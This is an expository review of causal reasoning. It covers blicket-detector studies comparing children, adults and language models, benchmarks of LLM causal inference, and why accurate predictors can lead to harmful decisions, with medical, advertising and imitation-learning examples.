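People also expect an event to have few causes. A full physical account of a vase breaking involves countless molecules, but people explain it by saying that the cat knocked it off the shelf. Adults in particular tend to assume that each cause is enough on its own to produce the effect, as when either a virus or a bacterium can cause a fever.

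Knowing what things mean can help people work out which cause produces which effect when several causes act at once. Suppose cause A produces effect a and cause B produces effect b. Someone who sees both pairs together also sees A followed by b and B followed by a, and can't tell which relations are real. In one experiment, 100 people assembled "builder" robots, whose parts determined the parts of a second robot that the builder made. For some participants, each part produced a part of the same category, such as a head for a head. For the rest, it produced a part of a different category. Participants completed 72 training trials and then 144 test trials, many with new combinations. During training, participants in the same-category condition relied more on the real relations, and their earnings depended less on how often they had met a particular target. Their bias towards matching categories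 helped because the experimenters had made meaning a reliable guide to cause. It would have slowed learning if heads had usually produced arms.

Lange and Kording similarly argue that a machine learning system that works among everyday objects should benefit from human-like assumptions, especially because people design most of those objects for other people to understand. The argument gives less support for using such assumptions in cell biology, where hundreds of genes may interact. The argument is also easy to make after the fact, since one can usually find some feature of human surroundings that suits a given bias. A stricter test would put people in a situation where the assumption is false and measure how quickly they give it up.

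### The blicket detector

Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced a task in 2000 that makes such a test possible. A machine lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it, and the learner has to work out which objects are blickets. The experimenter chooses either a disjunctive rule, under which any one blicket is enough, or a conjunctive rule, under which the machine needs two or more blickets together. Both rules have the same causal graph, with an arrow from each blicket to the machine, so they differ only in the mechanism.

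Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues, in *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, first showed people evidence for one rule and then gave them three new objects, D, E and F. Alone, D failed to start the machine three times and E failed once. D and F together started it twice, and all three together started it once. If one blicket is enough to start the machine, F must be a blicket and D and E can't be. If the machine needs two, D and F are both blickets and E remains uncertain. Whether a participant calls D a blicket therefore shows which rule they have in mind.

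The table gives the share of participants in the second experiment who called each object a blicket. Most of the children were four or five years old.

| Object | Children, after evidence that one is enough | Adults, after the same evidence | Children, after evidence that both are needed | Adults, after the same evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 32% | 11% | 92% | 25% |
| E | 28% | 11% | 68% | 11% |
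| F | 80% | 82% | 88% | 71% |

Both groups learned the disjunctive rule, but only the children readily learned the conjunctive one. The adults might have understood the machine but used the word "blicket" more strictly, so Lucas and colleagues also asked participants which objects they would use to turn the machine on. After the conjunctive evidence, 21 of 25 children chose several objects, while 18 of 28 adults chose only one. The children often called E a blicket, which suggests that they applied the label generously. But they called D a blicket significantly more often than E, and more often than an object they had never seen tested.

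Lucas and colleagues explain the difference through prior beliefs about rules. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an adult gives the conjunctive rule a prior probability of 2%, a child gives it 30%, and the training evidence is ten times as probable under the conjunctive rule as under the disjunctive one. The ratio is finite because a blicket might sometimes fail to start a faulty machine. After updating correctly by Bayes' rule, the adult gives the conjunctive rule a probability of 17% and the child gives it 81%. The adult's prior is an advantage when most machines are disjunctive.

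*Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history* (Gopnik, O'Grady and colleagues, 2017) extended the experiment to more age groups. Preschoolers were the most willing to accept the unusual rule, followed by school-age children, then adolescents and adults. One explanation is that people's beliefs become harder to change as they learn more. Another is that young children consider a wider range of possible explanations, whatever they already know. *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* reports the same pattern in low-income children and adults in Peru, so it is not unique to American students.

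In these experiments, people watched evidence that somebody else had chosen. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let adults run their own tests. The study had 306 participants and used four objects, with blickets renamed "nexioms" to avoid familiar wording. A third of the participants tested whatever combinations they liked. Each person in a second group watched the tests of someone in the first, so both groups saw the same evidence. Under the conjunctive rule, 69% of those who ran their own tests identified the exact set of nexioms, compared with 45% of those who watched. Those who ran their own tests also chose the right rule more often (82% compared with 69%), but with 51 people in each group this difference could be due to chance.

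People in the third group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's tests, and only 12% of them found the right objects. Samiei and colleagues conclude that learners need to see the outcomes of the tests they choose. But if the results did not come from the tests participants had in mind, the data were misleading, and a low score is unsurprising.

### Why the conjunctive rule seems harder

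Samiei and colleagues found that adults needed more tests for the conjunctive rule, about 9.6 on average compared with 6.4. They attribute this to conjunctive evidence being more ambiguous. The following calculation suggests that the order in which people run their tests matters at least as much.

With four objects, there are 16 possible sets of nexioms and two rules, which makes 32 explanations. Suppose A and B are the nexioms and a learner tests each object alone. If the rule is disjunctive, A and B start the machine and C and D don't, so only one explanation fits. If the rule is conjunctive, all four tests fail, and 12 explanations remain: the 11 ways in which two or more objects might be needed together, and the possibility that nothing works.

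Suppose the learner starts with all four objects and leaves out one at a time. Under the conjunctive rule, the machine fails when A or B is left out and works when C or D is left out. These four results leave only the correct explanation. Under the disjunctive rule, the machine works every time and many explanations remain. The two rules are symmetric, so neither is harder for a learner who considers both. Testing objects one at a time is efficient only for a learner who expects a single object to be enough to make the machine work.

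A learner without a preference could start with any two objects. Of the 32 explanations, 16 predict that the machine will light up and 16 that it won't, so either result removes half of them. A single object divides them less evenly, into 10 and 22.

*Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022) suggests that children's exploration depends little on the causal rule. When they explored freely, they averaged 12.45 actions under the conjunctive rule and 12.39 under the disjunctive one.

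### Causal facts in text

Language models can answer many causal questions by recalling what people have written. In 2023 Kıcıman and colleagues reported that GPT models picked the cause in 97% of a standard set of variable pairs, such as altitude and temperature. The models received only the names of the variables, so they could not have inferred the answers from measurements.

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Parrots* that such answers do not show causal understanding. A model can learn which causal statements tend to appear together in text without learning how to infer a cause. On their account, a correct answer repeats a correlation among causal facts. One reply is that text also contains records of interventions, and a model might learn from these to use experimental results, as Lampinen and colleagues argued about passive learning. Both claims can be true of the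 same model. It may have reliable information that smoking causes cancer, because researchers established this and wrote it down, and still fail to work out the causes in a system that nobody has described.

Replacing familiar variable names with meaningless ones shows how far a model's answers depend on recall. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) gave more than 20 language models stories about the economy, society or the weather, each describing two independent causes of one effect. The models answered 11 questions, each time giving a probability from 0 to 100 for one variable based on information about the others. The researchers compared the models' answers on these original stories with those of 48 university students. They also tested the models on a version in which random ten-character strings replaced the variable names.

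Many of the results concern explaining away. If a burglar or the wind can set off an alarm, hearing that the wind is strong makes a burglar less likely. Dettki and colleagues describe each participant's or model's judgements with the formula

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^c₁ (1 − m₂)^c₂.

Here c₁ and c₂ are 1 when the corresponding cause is present and 0 when it is absent, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the causes, and b is the probability that something unmentioned produces the effect. The formula is a probabilistic version of the disjunctive rule.

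Suppose a burglar and wind can each set off an alarm. Each is present half the time and has a strength of 0.8, and the probability b that unmentioned causes set off the alarm is 0.1. If the alarm rings when there is no wind, the probability of a burglar is 89%. If there is wind, it is 54%. With strengths of 0.5 and b at 0.3, the probability falls only from 68% to 56%. People who expect many unmentioned causes should therefore explain away less.

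The students' judgements fell by about 10 percentage points, and most models' by considerably more. Compared with the students, most models also treated the stated causes as stronger and unmentioned causes as less important. The students' small drop is therefore not necessarily a mistake, and Dettki and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts did not say whether to consider other causes. The students also let the presence of one cause change their estimate of the other, even when they knew nothing about the effect and had read that the causes were independent. This departure from the standard model is harder to defend, and most language models did not make it.

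Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed much the same pattern of answers with random names, with irrelevant text added, and with or without step-by-step reasoning. Smaller models were less consistent, but step-by-step reasoning often helped. A year earlier, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) had tested four models in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, and all four violated the independence of causes to some degree.

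A model can't rely on recalled facts about the economy to give consistent answers about random strings. But every prompt stated which variables caused which, so the experiment tests whether a model can apply a causal graph, not whether it can find one. The experiment also has no human results for the random names or the irrelevant text.

### Inferring causes from evidence in the prompt

Two benchmarks from 2023 tested more formal causal reasoning. CLadder gave models the causal graph and the necessary probabilities, and they had to choose and apply the right formula to work out the consequences. Corr2Cause gave them correlations and independences among variables, and they had to judge whether a causal claim followed. The 17 language models in the original Corr2Cause experiments scored close to random guessing. Further training raised the scores, but they fell again when the researchers renamed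 the variables or rephrased the questions. The models in these studies are now several generations old.

Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on many short examples of causal axioms, which are general rules for reasoning about graphs. One such rule is that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. On questions about longer chains and branching graphs, the transformer performed as well as some much larger models, including GPT-4. This shows that a network can learn a rule of causal reasoning from examples and apply it to larger structures. As in CLadder, however, the questions state which variables directly cause which.

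In a blicket test, the learner must infer which objects are causes. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) recounts that two early language models, GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, could not work out the causal structure from observations alone. GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, tested newer models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek's chat and reasoning models, and the smaller QwQ and Gemma 3. They gave the models a text version of the experiment by Lucas and colleagues, in which training evidence for one rule is followed by ambiguous evidence about new objects. The models generally answered like adults. Even after evidence for the conjunctive rule, they tended to answer that the key object was not a blicket, while four-year-olds in the human data correctly applied the rule.

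Another experiment tested inference separately from exploration. All the models received the same records of tests on eight objects, two of which were blickets. In one version, a program had chosen the most informative test at each step, and its records left only one possible explanation. Every model did better on the conjunctive rule with these records than with records of GPT-4o's exploration. But only DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to a perfect score, and GPT-4o still did worse on the conjunctive rule than on the disjunctive one. The failure therefore comes partly from poor choice of tests and partly from poor use of the evidence.

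GX-Chen and colleagues suspect that the models acquired the bias from text written by adults, but nobody has tested this by changing the training text and measuring the effect. Disjunctive causes may also be more common in the world the text describes, in which case a model could learn the bias from accurate descriptions.

The same researchers reduced the bias without retraining the models. They asked a model for many possible explanations, removed duplicates and treated the rest as equally likely. They then told the model to choose actions that would eliminate as many of these explanations as possible. If 95 of 100 suggestions are the same disjunctive explanation and the other five are conjunctive explanations that differ from each other, the procedure gives each of the six a weight of one-sixth. With enough different explanations at the start, the models did as well on the conjunctive rule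 as on the disjunctive one. The method depends on the model suggesting the right explanation at least once, which is easier with two known rules than in open-ended research.

### Choosing experiments

When GX-Chen and colleagues let the models choose their own tests, some explored no better than a program that moved objects at random. The models explored the conjunctive rule less efficiently, but not because it is inherently harder to explore. A program that chose the most informative tests always found the answer, and needed about as many actions for either rule.

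Samiei and colleagues gave six models from 2025 the same task as their human participants. Each model had 24 trials per rule. The table shows how often each learner found both the right objects and the right rule.

| Learner | Disjunctive rule | Conjunctive rule | Average tests in successful conjunctive trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who ran their own tests | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 | 10.4 |
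| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 12.0 |

All the models did worse on the conjunctive rule, as did the adults, but the difference was small for GPT-5. It succeeded in 92% of conjunctive trials, compared with 67% for the adults. Samiei and colleagues stress that the models still lag behind the best human participants, but they define these as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy.

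GPT-5's lead over the average adult is uncertain. The 24 trials were only six arrangements of objects, each run four times with a setting that makes a model's answers vary little, so they provide less evidence than 24 separate problems would. GPT-5 may also have learned from published blicket studies that such machines sometimes need two objects. The test calls the objects nexioms instead of blickets, but the task has the same structure. A machine with an unfamiliar rule, such as lighting up only for an odd number of objects, would better test whether a model can discover a new mechanism.

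No one appears to have published a blicket comparison between people and the frontier models of 2026. The closest recent evidence is *CauProphet* (Wu and Lu, 2026), which describes an agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an openly available model released that year. The agent records causal hypotheses, tests them with statistical tools and revises them as evidence arrives. In three simulated systems with 800 observations each, it had the lowest average error in estimating the effects of interventions. In a replay of real news, it gave the highest probability to the eventual answer in 28.6% of its predictions, compared with 21.3% for an ordinary agent.

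The forecasting test covered only 24 questions, with repeated predictions on each, so a few questions could easily account for the difference. Wu and Lu's results also measure the benefit of the software around DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so they provide little evidence about which causal assumptions the model makes without it, or about how it compares with people.

### A probe for the assumptions of a trained model

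Blicket tests reveal a learner's assumptions by giving it evidence that fits more than one rule. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to trained networks, in a method they call an inductive bias probe. They specify the underlying structure that a model is supposed to have learned, train the model further on small new tasks whose answers depend only on that structure, and examine how it generalises to other inputs. A model that has learned the structure should treat two inputs alike if they differ only in irrelevant details.

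Vafa and colleagues' best-known test uses planetary orbits. They trained a transformer on simulated solar systems until it could predict the planets' positions accurately. In Newtonian mechanics, those positions follow from the gravitational force between two bodies, which is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. They then trained the model further to predict the forces and looked for a simple formula that described its answers. The formula was not Newton's law, and it differed between samples of solar systems.

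Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with a force. Kepler's description is enough to predict accurately where an undisturbed planet will be next year, but predicting what would happen if someone doubled the mass of its star requires knowing the mechanism that produces the orbit.

The negative result shows that this network did not use Newton's law when it generalised to a closely related task, despite its accuracy on the original one. It doesn't prove that the network contains no information about forces, because a short period of further training might fail to bring that information out.

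## Why a good predictor can lead to a bad decision

A doctor who uses an accurate risk score to choose a treatment can still treat the wrong patients, because the treatment is supposed to change the outcome that the score predicts. By contrast, Kepler's ellipses are enough for pointing a telescope at a planet, because pointing it doesn't move the planet.

### Risk and effect

A prediction model estimates E[Y | x], the average outcome among people with features x. Choosing between two actions, a and a′, requires the difference that the choice would make for those people:

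E[Y | do(a), x] − E[Y | do(a′), x].

Suppose Y is a heart attack and the choice is whether to give a preventive drug. A clinic has two groups of 100 patients and enough of the drug for one group.

| Group | Risk without the drug | Risk with the drug | Heart attacks prevented by treating the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 38% | 2 |
| B | 20% | 5% | 15 |

A model trained on untreated patients predicts a 40% risk of heart attack for group A and 20% for group B, and both figures are exactly right. If the clinic chooses the patients at highest risk, it treats group A and prevents 2 heart attacks, whereas choosing the patients who benefit most from treatment would mean treating group B and preventing 15. More accurate risk predictions wouldn't improve the clinic's choice, because they don't measure how much treatment reduces the risk.

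Ranking by risk would have worked if the drug had cut everyone's risk by a quarter. Group A would then have gained 10 percentage points and group B only 5. The risk predictions are the same in both cases, so they can't show which ranking is right.

Training records usually include treated patients as well, and the model then learns an average over past practice:

E[Y | x] = Σ_a P(a | x) · E[Y | a, x].

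Here P(a | x) is how often doctors chose action a for patients with features x. If they had always given the drug to group B and never to group A, the model would predict a risk of 40% for A and 5% for B. Group B's risk would return to 20% if the clinic stopped treating it, but the predictions would make B seem to need the drug least.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a pattern of this kind that researchers found in a mid-1990s project on pneumonia. The project aimed to predict each patient's probability of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One program learned readable rules, one of which assigned pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death than other patients.

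The pattern was real because doctors regarded asthma as dangerous and usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk about the project, adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner. The rule therefore predicted deaths correctly under existing care. A hospital that used it to send asthma patients home would have removed the care that kept their risk low.

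The researchers noticed the problem before any trial began. Their most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't. The team still chose logistic regression. They knew ways to correct a network's treatment of asthma but couldn't tell what similar patterns it might have learned, for example about pregnant women.

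Caruana and colleagues later trained a more readable model on records of 14,199 patients from the project. The model adds up a separate contribution from each feature and from a few pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843. It too predicted low risk for asthma patients, and it also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk. The researchers suspect that early or aggressive care explains these patterns as well.

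An expert can delete the asthma term from such a model or make it positive. Deleting it gives asthma patients the same predicted risk as otherwise similar patients, which is still too low if asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous for patients treated at home. If nearly every asthma patient in the records received intensive care, the correct value for the term can't be estimated from those records and has to come from medical knowledge or another source of data. Retraining without the asthma feature might not remove the pattern, because the records also include wheezing, which is associated with asthma.

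### Harm that leaves accuracy intact

A hospital might hope to catch such mistakes by checking a model's accuracy after doctors start using it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that this check can fail. In its hypothetical example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then reserves radiotherapy for patients with the best prospects. But fast-growing tumours, which kill sooner, also respond better to radiotherapy.

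The following numbers are invented. Half the patients have fast-growing tumours, and radiotherapy helps only them.

| Who receives radiotherapy | Survival, slow-growing tumours | Survival, fast-growing tumours | Overall survival | The model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.71 |

The new policy causes one patient in ten to die within six months, yet the model's AUC rises. This happens because withdrawing treatment from the patients with the worse prognosis widens the gap between them and the other patients, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart.

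Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this happens in a simple setting. The treatment and outcome each have two values, and a two-valued feature divides patients into two groups. Before the model was introduced, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the group whose predicted probability of the outcome exceeds a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same, and both outcomes remain possible in each group. If the treatment never lowers the probability of the predicted outcome, the AUC stays the same or rises. The policy does harm if it takes a helpful treatment away from a group or gives a group a harmful one. Both conditions hold in the radiotherapy example. Neither depends on the model's original accuracy, so a high AUC in earlier validation studies does not protect against this harm.

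In this setting only one group's treatment changes, so an analyst who knows the earlier policy can tell whether the new policy helped from whether the AUC rises or falls.

| Policy based on the model | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients with a good prognosis | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat patients with a good prognosis | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
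| Treat patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The last row covers a common use of risk scores. Suppose a new drug cuts the risk of a heart attack from 20% to 10% in a high-risk group, while an equally large group goes untreated and stays at 5%. The model's AUC falls from 0.67 to 0.59 because the drug works. A hospital that withdrew the model for poor performance would undo this reduction in risk.

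Calibration, a different measure of accuracy, is the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, 40% of the patients to whom it assigns a probability of 40% have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in their setting a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changed nobody's treatment, or changed it only where the treatment has no effect. In the radiotherapy example, calibration fails because the model predicts 40% survival for patients of whom only 20% now survive. But it would also have failed if the policy had saved lives.

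In simulations with moderate treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1. The problem therefore doesn't depend on extreme numbers, though the simulations don't measure how often it occurs in hospitals. Doctors do use prognostic scores to spare patients with small cell lung cancer treatment that is expected to be futile. Whether this does harm depends on how well those patients would have responded. The proofs don't cover cases where the earlier treatment policy already varied between patients, as most policies do.

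The direct way to check a model is to measure what happens to patients. Comparing survival before and after deployment can mislead if other things changed at the same time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend a cluster randomised trial that randomly selects which caregivers can use the model.

### Predictions that change the data

Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" in 2020 for cases where using a model changes the data it is meant to predict. They distinguish two goals. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data its use produces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error when each is measured on the data its own use produces.

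Neither stability nor optimality protects patients. Suppose the medical centre treats anyone with a predicted survival above 50%, and retrains its model on records from after it adopted this policy. The new model predicts 60% survival for slow-growing tumours and 20% for fast-growing ones. It is stable, because it is calibrated and leads to the same treatments, so further retraining does not change it. It is also optimal if we measure error by the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. Its error is 0.20, whereas the error under the old policy of treating everyone could not fall below 0.24. A training objective that counts only errors rewards withholding radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, because this makes their deaths more predictable.

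From then on, nobody with a fast-growing tumour receives radiotherapy, so nobody can learn from new records that it worked. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) defines a steady state as one in which an agent does what seems best given its beliefs, and those beliefs can explain the results. In one of the paper's examples, a tribe believes that the sun will not rise unless they pray before dawn. They have never missed a day, so every sunrise has been consistent with the belief.

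### Decisions that need only a prediction

Some actions have no influence on the uncertain outcome. In 2015 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues contrasted two decisions about rain. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs a forecast, while someone deciding whether to perform a rain dance needs to know if dancing causes rain. If u(a, y) is the value of taking action a when the outcome is y, the expected value of the action is

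Σ_y u(a, y) · P(y | do(a), x).

Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, so P(y | do(a), x) equals P(y | x), which an ordinary model can estimate. If getting soaked is five times as bad as carrying the umbrella, it is worth carrying whenever the chance of rain exceeds 20%. The calculation still uses the causal fact that umbrellas keep people dry, but the model doesn't have to learn that from weather records.

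Prescribing antibiotics has a similar structure. The drug helps if the patient has a bacterial infection, and the prescription can't change whether the patient already had one. *Complementarities between algorithmic and human decision-making* values each treated infection at α and sets the cost of each prescription at β. The gain from replacing doctors' choices dᵢ with an algorithm's choices δᵢ is then

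α Σᵢ yᵢ(δᵢ − dᵢ) − β Σᵢ(δᵢ − dᵢ),

where yᵢ is 1 if patient i has a bacterial infection and 0 otherwise. Nobody knows the right α and β, so the study looks for rules that treat the same number of infections with fewer prescriptions. Such a rule is better for any positive β. For example, if doctors treat 30 infections with 50 prescriptions and a rule treats 30 with 40, the gain is 10β. An analyst can calculate this from past records if they show who was infected, including among patients who received no antibiotics.

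Whether an action affects the outcome is itself a causal question. Kern, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms for reliable decision-making need causal reasoning*, suggest that prediction may suffice for hospital discharge, because sending a patient home typically doesn't alter the course of the disease. That is plausible for someone who has finished treatment. But hospital care kept the asthma patients with pneumonia alive, so a similar choice between hospital and home required knowing its effect on them.

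### When a biased estimate is good enough

Even when an action affects the outcome, a good decision may not require an accurate estimate of the effect. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, consider a firm that wants to send an offer to every customer whose probability of buying would rise by at least 1 percentage point as a result. If the true effect on a customer is 2 points, an estimate of 10 leads to the right decision and an estimate of 0.5 leads to the wrong one, although 0.5 is much closer to the true effect.

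They propose judging a policy, meaning a rule that assigns an action to each person, by its regret. If Y is a benefit and a*(x) is the best action for people with features x, the regret of a policy π is

E[Y | do(a*(x)), x] − E[Y | do(π(x)), x],

averaged over everyone. An error in an estimated effect adds to regret only if it changes the chosen action.

Confounded data can therefore sometimes lead to better decisions than a small experiment. Suppose again that the true effect is 2 points and the threshold is 1. The estimates in the table are normally distributed across samples.

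| Source of the estimate | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Probability of the wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiment | 2 | 2 | 31% |
| Large dataset with mild confounding | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2% |
| Large dataset with strong confounding | 0.5 | 0.25 | 98% |

With more data, the mildly confounded estimate would almost always lead to the right decision and the strongly confounded one to the wrong decision almost always. An analyst can't tell from the confounded records alone which case applies. In the lung clinic, the observed difference of 10 percentage points and the true effect of 4 points both favour discouraging smoking. But in the drug example from Bareinboim and colleagues, an analyst who trusted the observed difference would have recommended a drug that lowered survival.

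Firms often advertise to the people most likely to buy, without estimating the ad's effect on them. Fernández-Loría and Provost tested this approach with data from the advertising company Criteo, which had shown an ad to a random 85% of 13,979,592 users. They trained one decision tree to predict the ad's effect on each user, and another to predict who would buy without seeing the ad. The second tree learned only from users who had not seen the ad, so the first had more than six times as much training data. On held-out users, targeting with the second tree produced at least as many purchases as targeting with the first, whatever share of users received the ad.

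This happened because the features that predicted purchases also predicted the ad's effect, and purchases were easier to predict. Fernández-Loría and Provost say that outcome predictions can reasonably substitute for effect estimates when outcomes and effects are correlated, outcomes are easier to estimate, and the task is to rank people. They also cite failures in customer retention, where contacting some customers makes them more likely to leave. In the two-group example, the higher-risk group had the smaller effect, so the first condition failed. The Criteo result comes from one dataset and two simple models, and the researchers could establish it only because Criteo had randomised who saw the ad.

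### Evaluating a policy from past records

Randomised records let an analyst estimate how a policy would have performed without putting it into practice. The analyst keeps only the records of people who happened to receive the action the policy would have chosen. Suppose a trial gave the heart drug to a random half of group A and a random half of group B. For the policy "treat only group B", the matching records are the untreated people in A, 40% of whom had a heart attack, and the treated people in B, 5% of whom did. If the groups are the same size, the estimated heart attack rate under this policy is 22.5%. The estimate is 29% for "treat only group A" and 30% for treating no one.

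If the probability of treatment varied from person to person, the analyst uses inverse probability weighting and gives each matching record a weight of 1/P(aᵢ | xᵢ). The estimated average outcome under policy π is then

(1/n) Σᵢ 1{aᵢ = π(xᵢ)} · yᵢ / P(aᵢ | xᵢ),

where the term in braces counts as 1 if the recorded action matches the policy and 0 otherwise.

Without randomisation, the same calculation depends on three assumptions, which Kern and colleagues set out. CausalPFN's prior contains the first two:

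- **Unconfoundedness:** there are no hidden confounders. This fails if doctors treat patients who look frail and the records don't mention frailty.
- **Positivity:** every kind of person had some chance of each action. If every asthma patient went to intensive care, no records match a policy of sending them home.
- **No interference:** one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. This fails if admitting one patient to intensive care takes the last bed.

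*A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) points out that most methods that learn policies by reinforcement learning rely on assumptions like the first and third, though researchers don't always state them. A trial's design ensures that the first two hold, at least for the trial population. Kern and colleagues regard unverifiable assumptions as a warning against deployment when decisions affect health, safety or legal outcomes. For low-stakes choices such as music recommendations, they accept that a model built without causal reasoning may do well enough.

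*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) applies these ideas to a field experiment with more than 53,000 college students. The experimenters sent messages encouraging students to renew their financial aid applications before a non-binding deadline. In one year, 37% of students would have filed early without a message, and messaging everyone raised that figure by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

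The researchers found that, when messaging only some students to save effort, the best ones to target were those with an intermediate probability of renewing, and that targeting those least likely to renew was detrimental. A plausible reason is that the students most likely to renew file anyway, while those least likely to renew face obstacles that a reminder can't remove. Under the researchers' preferred policy, messaging half of the students would achieve an estimated 75% of the benefit of messaging everyone, or about 4.8 points, compared with 3.2 for a random half.

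The researchers also propose hybrid policies that combine predicted outcomes with estimated effects. Outcomes are easier to estimate accurately, but effects are the right criterion for choosing whom to message. In such a hybrid, an ordinary predictive model can rank students by how likely they are to renew, and the experiment is then needed only to find where in that ranking the messages work.

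## Agents that learn the wrong cause of a good action

Most of the decisions discussed so far happen once for each person. A self-driving car or a game-playing program acts many times a second, and each action affects what it observes next. If it has learned the wrong cause for a good action, its first mistakes can lead it into situations its training data didn't cover.

### The brake light

Imitation learning trains a policy on recordings of an expert. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, a model learns to predict the expert's actions from what the expert saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on images of the road and the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded driver's actions well, but it doesn't brake for a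 pedestrian, because the light stays off until something applies the brake. The same network drives well if the dashboard is hidden during training.

A rough calculation shows why training favours a policy that relies on the light. Suppose the recordings have ten frames a second, and the driver brakes twice a minute for two seconds each time. A policy that repeats the previous action, which the light reveals, is wrong only when braking starts or stops, so it makes four errors in each minute's 600 frames. A policy that relies on the view of the road and is wrong on 1% of frames makes six. The first policy is more accurate by the usual measure, but a car that follows it and starts with its brakes off never brakes.

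The driver's previous action and situation confound the relationship between the light and the current action. They determine whether the light is on, and because a hazard usually lasts longer than one frame, they also make it likely that the driver is still braking. If someone switched the light on by hand, the driver would ignore it. A classifier's shortcut typically fails when the environment changes, but this one can fail on the same road. Putting the model in control is enough to cause a distribution shift, because the light now depends on the model's actions instead of the expert driver's.

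To measure the effect, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs for two simulated control tasks and three Atari video games. Policies given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to match policies without it or never matched them. In the tennis-like game Pong, the policy given the previous action predicted the expert's moves better on held-out recordings but scored fewer points when it played.

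In an experiment by Dequan Wang and others in a realistic driving game, giving the model the car's recent path improved its predictions of the expert, but the average distance it drove fell from 269 to 145 and its collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5. The collision counts varied widely between runs. Recent history is useful to a driver, but it also reveals the previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this version of causal confusion the copycat problem.

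### Choosing between candidate graphs

De Haan and colleagues propose a remedy that starts by listing possible causes of the expert's action. With n input variables there are 2ⁿ candidate graphs, since each variable either has an arrow to the action or doesn't. A list G of ones and zeros represents a graph, where 1 marks an arrow. For the inputs "pedestrian", "traffic light" and "brake light", the correct list is (1, 1, 0).

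Training a separate policy for each graph would take too long, so a single network is trained for all of them. At each training step, a graph G is drawn at random, the inputs that G marks 0 are set to zero, and the network receives the remaining inputs along with G. It learns to predict the expert's action as well as it can from those inputs. After training, the network given a particular G acts as the policy for that graph.

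The recordings can't show which policy to use, so the learner needs new evidence. It can get this in two ways:

- **Trial episodes.** The learner runs the policy for one graph, records the total reward, and repeats this for others. A linear regression estimates how much each input raises or lowers the reward, and the learner then tries promising graphs more often.
- **Expert queries.** The learner finds situations in which the candidate policies disagree most and asks the expert what to do. It then favours the graphs whose policies best predict the answers.

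The regression makes the search manageable because it estimates only 31 numbers, whereas 30 inputs allow more than a billion graphs. It assumes that each input's effect on the reward does not depend on the other inputs. This assumption fails if, for example, two cameras show the same pedestrian and the agent needs only one of them.

On the two control tasks, tens of trial episodes were enough to recover most of the lost performance and identify the true causes. A few expert queries also helped. DAgger, an established method in which the expert labels situations that the learner gets into, needed hundreds of queries on one task and tens of thousands on the other to reach similar rewards. In the Atari games, trial episodes improved all three scores, but expert queries did not work.

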